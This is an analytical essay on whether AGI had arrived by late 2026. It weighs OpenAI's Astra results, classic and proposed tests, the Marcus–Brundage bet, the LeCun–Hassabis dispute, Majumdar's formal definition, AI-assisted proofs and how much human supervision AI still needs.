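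The Next Web reports that Brockman did use a definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", and attributes it to OpenAI's charter. But the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and neither wording appears in his published remarks from the briefing. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) printed the charter's definition next to the claim, but Franzen added it. The AGI Society therefore seems right that neither man specified a threshold. OpenAI's launch posts listed test results and did not use the word "AGI". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

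### Astra and the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and no direct results for Astra on some abilities that researchers consider important.

For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace test by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design. This test suits hand-written programs better than neural networks, because a network's makers can rarely explain a particular output in detail, so almost everything it produces might count.

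Some of the older proposals require a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra cannot attempt without a robot. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs a machine can do. This is close to OpenAI's definition, and no single benchmark covers it.

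The nearest available evidence comes from tests of computer and office work, where Astra is much weaker than in mathematics. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's models are improving quickly at this work. The company reports that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with about 40 for Astra. Still, an assistant that fails more than a quarter of its computer tasks needs somebody to check its work. The scores alone do not show whether Astra is better or worse than an office worker, because people would not score 100% either.

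### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. He said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports, and he referred to ten tasks from a bet he had already made with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, disagree about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these by the end of 2027:

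1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
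7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, with little or no human help.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. These odds are fair to Brundage only if the chance of success is at least 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%.

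The evidence is strongest for the tenth task. Astra has formalised and verified a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but the task requires a system that can handle any proof. Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games is relevant to the fourth task, though these games are far simpler than most commercial ones. Success on the seventh and eighth tasks depends on the judges' taste, and the condition "with little or no human help" excludes much of what people have achieved with AI so far.

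Roytburg presents the list as a practical version of the "well-educated adult" standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use. But very few well-educated adults could do the seventh, eighth or ninth task, and someone who failed only those three would score seven out of ten and lose the bet. Forrester reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. A system that completed eight tasks would very probably be an AGI, but so might one that completed only seven.

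### Written problems and the physical world

Several researchers think that AGI, or something close to it, already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that it had arrived, because language models could do tasks they had not been trained to do. Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed, regards language as a special task because predicting the next word of any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, makes the more limited claim that AI's general ability on written problems already exceeds most people's.

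Yann LeCun argued in July 2026 that general AI has not arrived, citing robots and continuous data such as video. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list every way the next second of a video might continue. An agent that acts in the physical world has to ignore most of that detail and predict what matters, such as whether a cup is about to fall. LeCun doubts that methods that work well on text will be enough for this.

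Wilson and LeCun could both be right, because Wilson is talking about written problems and LeCun about the physical world. They disagree about AGI only if "general" has to cover both. Definitions that leave out physical skills, such as loading a dishwasher, still require vision. The errors that the best models made with pictures in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that LeCun has identified a real weakness that is not confined to robots.

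Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. This objection is reasonable if AGI is defined by learning efficiency, but irrelevant under OpenAI's definition, which is only about results. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do himself. This criticism is weak, since matching an experienced researcher would exceed most standards of human ability. His more serious complaint is that the model lacks a creative spark.

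Two Australian specialists doubted the claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that he is right. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, thinks Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That is a good reason to call the claim unproven, but not to call it false, because a denial needs a stable definition too.

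### Can any intelligence be general?

In December 2025 LeCun had gone further and said that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine most of the problems they are unable to solve. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but held that brains and large AI models are general in the sense that their design could let them learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

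LeCun answered with a calculation. The nerve from the eye has about a million fibres. Suppose each one is either on or off, and a visual task is to answer yes or no to each possible pattern:

1. A million fibres can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030.
2. Each pattern can have either answer, so the number of possible tasks is 2^(10^301,030).
3. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 binary digits describe each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ digits describe the whole brain.
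4. Brains can therefore differ in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways, and can perform at most that many of the tasks.

Any brain could therefore perform only a tiny share of possible tasks. The arithmetic is right, but it has little to do with what people usually mean by "general". Nearly all of these tasks assign yes and no without any pattern, so performing one requires memorising an astronomically long list of answers. No finite machine could do better, and doing better would be of no use to anyone. Arguments against AGI based on the no-free-lunch theorems have the same weakness.

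Hassabis's criterion, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A computer from the 1950s with unlimited time and memory could also learn anything computable, by trying every possible program. A general system differs from a narrow one in how much it can learn with realistic resources, and about which tasks. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objects to calling human-level ability "general" and Hassabis does not.

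### The Relativity of AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to make the dependence on tasks exact. To claim that an agent A is an AGI, a person must also specify:

- T, the family of tasks that count
- μ, the task distribution, which gives the probability of each task
- Π, the measure of performance on a task
- B, the agent's budget of computation, memory, examples, time and tools

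The agent then has to satisfy nine conditions. Five concern breadth, adapting to a new task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills and coping with small changes. The other four concern autonomy, the use of tools, realistic confidence and obedience to constraints. The condition for breadth is:

Pr[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn at random from μ, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of tasks the agent may fail. If δ is 5%, the agent must have at least a 95% chance of passing a random task.

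Majumdar first proves that the definition needs μ. An agent that can translate French but cannot cook meets the condition for breadth if μ contains only translation, but not if μ contains only cooking. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without a stated task distribution is undefined rather than false. This is a fair criticism of Huang's post, since he didn't indicate which tasks he had in mind. It is less damaging to Hendrycks and colleagues, who list the abilities they test and give each one equal weight.

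A further theorem is meant to show that AGI is fragile because an "arbitrarily small" change in the task distribution can destroy it. The proof adds a task that the agent fails and assigns that task a probability η. But η has to be larger than δ, the failure rate the definition allows, so the change cannot be arbitrarily small unless the definition allows almost no failures. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks and the limit is 5%. If the change makes no set of tasks more than 3 percentage points more likely, the failure rate stays within 5% and the agent still passes.

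The proof of the robustness theorem contains a similar mistake. It treats any loss of performance after the tasks change as a violation, although the condition explicitly allows losses on a share of the tasks. Both proofs work if the agent is never allowed to fail, but no person could meet that standard.

### Can anyone certify an AGI?

Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extending Turing's work on what programs cannot decide. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can always determine correctly from another program's code whether it has that property. Being an AGI is such a property, so no program can correctly sort all possible programs into AGIs and the rest.

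One can still reach the right verdict about a single system, just as programmers can prove that a particular program stops despite the halting problem. It is also unclear whether Rice's theorem applies, because it concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar gives every agent a limited budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, an examiner could in principle run the agent on all of them.

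Majumdar also argues that no examiner who watches an agent attempt a random sample of tasks can be reliably right about every possible task distribution. This is true of borderline cases, since a small sample cannot distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.001%. But the proof compares a distribution in which the agent never fails with one in which it fails more than δ of the time, and an examiner could easily tell these apart. If δ is 5%, the chance that 300 random tasks would include no failures in the second case is less than 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million.

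Practical testing is therefore still possible. An examiner can specify which tasks to include, test the system on a random sample of them and count the failures. If the system passes 300 tasks in a row, the examiner can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of such tasks. Drawing the sample is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the tasks people do and how often they do each one. Existing benchmarks are not random samples from such a list.

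### The proofs of November 2026

The most impressive new evidence of the autumn came from mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he developed it with Anthropic's model, Claude, in about six weeks. The proof was some 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean, whose community certified it the next day. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP.

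Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove either result, so AI can now do some mathematics that no human has managed. This also largely fulfils Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, although it happened about 59 years later than they predicted and the conjecture came from Riemann.

The AI proofs are weaker evidence of breadth. Models such as Claude also write software and hold conversations, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. But the proof checker Lean can reject any invalid step in a proof, and most work has no comparable check. For example, no program can check in the same way whether a manager has handled a complaint well or a teacher has understood why a pupil is stuck.

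People also contributed. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a November result about the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed work on the proof. VentureBeat concludes that human researchers still set the agenda and provide the initial strategies. Human mathematicians also have supervisors and collaborators, so such help does not disqualify a system from general intelligence, but it does matter for a definition that requires autonomy. No one can tell from these successes how far the models would have got alone.

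The achievements also belong to different systems. Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, while an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the Navier-Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Across the industry, if one model is best at proofs, another at games and a third at controlling robots, they might together cover a wide range of human abilities without any of them being an AGI.

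### How much supervision AI still needs

Software is one of the kinds of work that AI does best, and companies have strong reasons to automate it. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Some of this involvement may reflect caution, because a company might want a person to approve changes that AI could have made alone. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that "highly autonomous" systems already outperform people at most valuable work.

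Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. He told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that he had to supervise it for three hours. His trial covered only one task and used the model before Astra, so it is mainly an illustration.

Halperin also proposes looking at real interest rates, or interest rates minus inflation. If investors expected AGI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release had little effect on them. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases, which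 suggests that investors had expected more from the models. However, bond prices reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and an AGI could exist for years before businesses reorganised their work around it.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes a related argument from a 2025 finding that only a minority of companies reported meaningful returns from AI. This too is indirect evidence, because a company can waste a capable program just as it can waste a capable employee. The systems those companies used were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

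### The definitions one by one

Whether AGI had arrived by December 2026 depends on the definition:

| Definition or test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: able to attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Met, by his account since the first large language models |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous and better than humans at most valuable work | Not met |
| ARC Prize: can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Met for small games, untested for most other skills |
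| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten components of cognition | Not met |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median adult on ten faculties | Untested as a whole |
| Chollet: no tasks left that are easy for people and hard for AI | Not met |
| Huang's test from March: builds a company worth $1 billion | No known example |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Undecided until the end of 2027 |

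OpenAI's definition is further from being met than its president's remarks suggest. Current AI clearly falls short if "economically valuable work" includes nursing, building and cooking. The gap is much smaller if the phrase means only work at a computer, and the best models often outperform skilled people in programming and mathematics. But the definition requires success at most such work and high autonomy, and the scores on office tasks are not evidence of either.

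Models fall short of the breadth definition for a different reason. GPT-4 scored 27% on it and GPT-5 less than 60%, and both scored zero on storing long-term memories. The models of late 2026 are much better and can keep notes, but even the best still make enough mistakes with simple pictures to keep their total below 100%.

ARC Prize's definition is the hardest to judge because nobody has run a test like ARC-AGI-3 on skills that take people months or years to learn, such as a trade or profession.

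It would be easier to settle whether a system meets the standard of Burnell and colleagues if someone gave new questions on each cognitive faculty to a sample of adults and to a single system, using the same harness throughout. A system could meet the standard without being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis or write an Oscar-winning screenplay, since the median adult can do neither.
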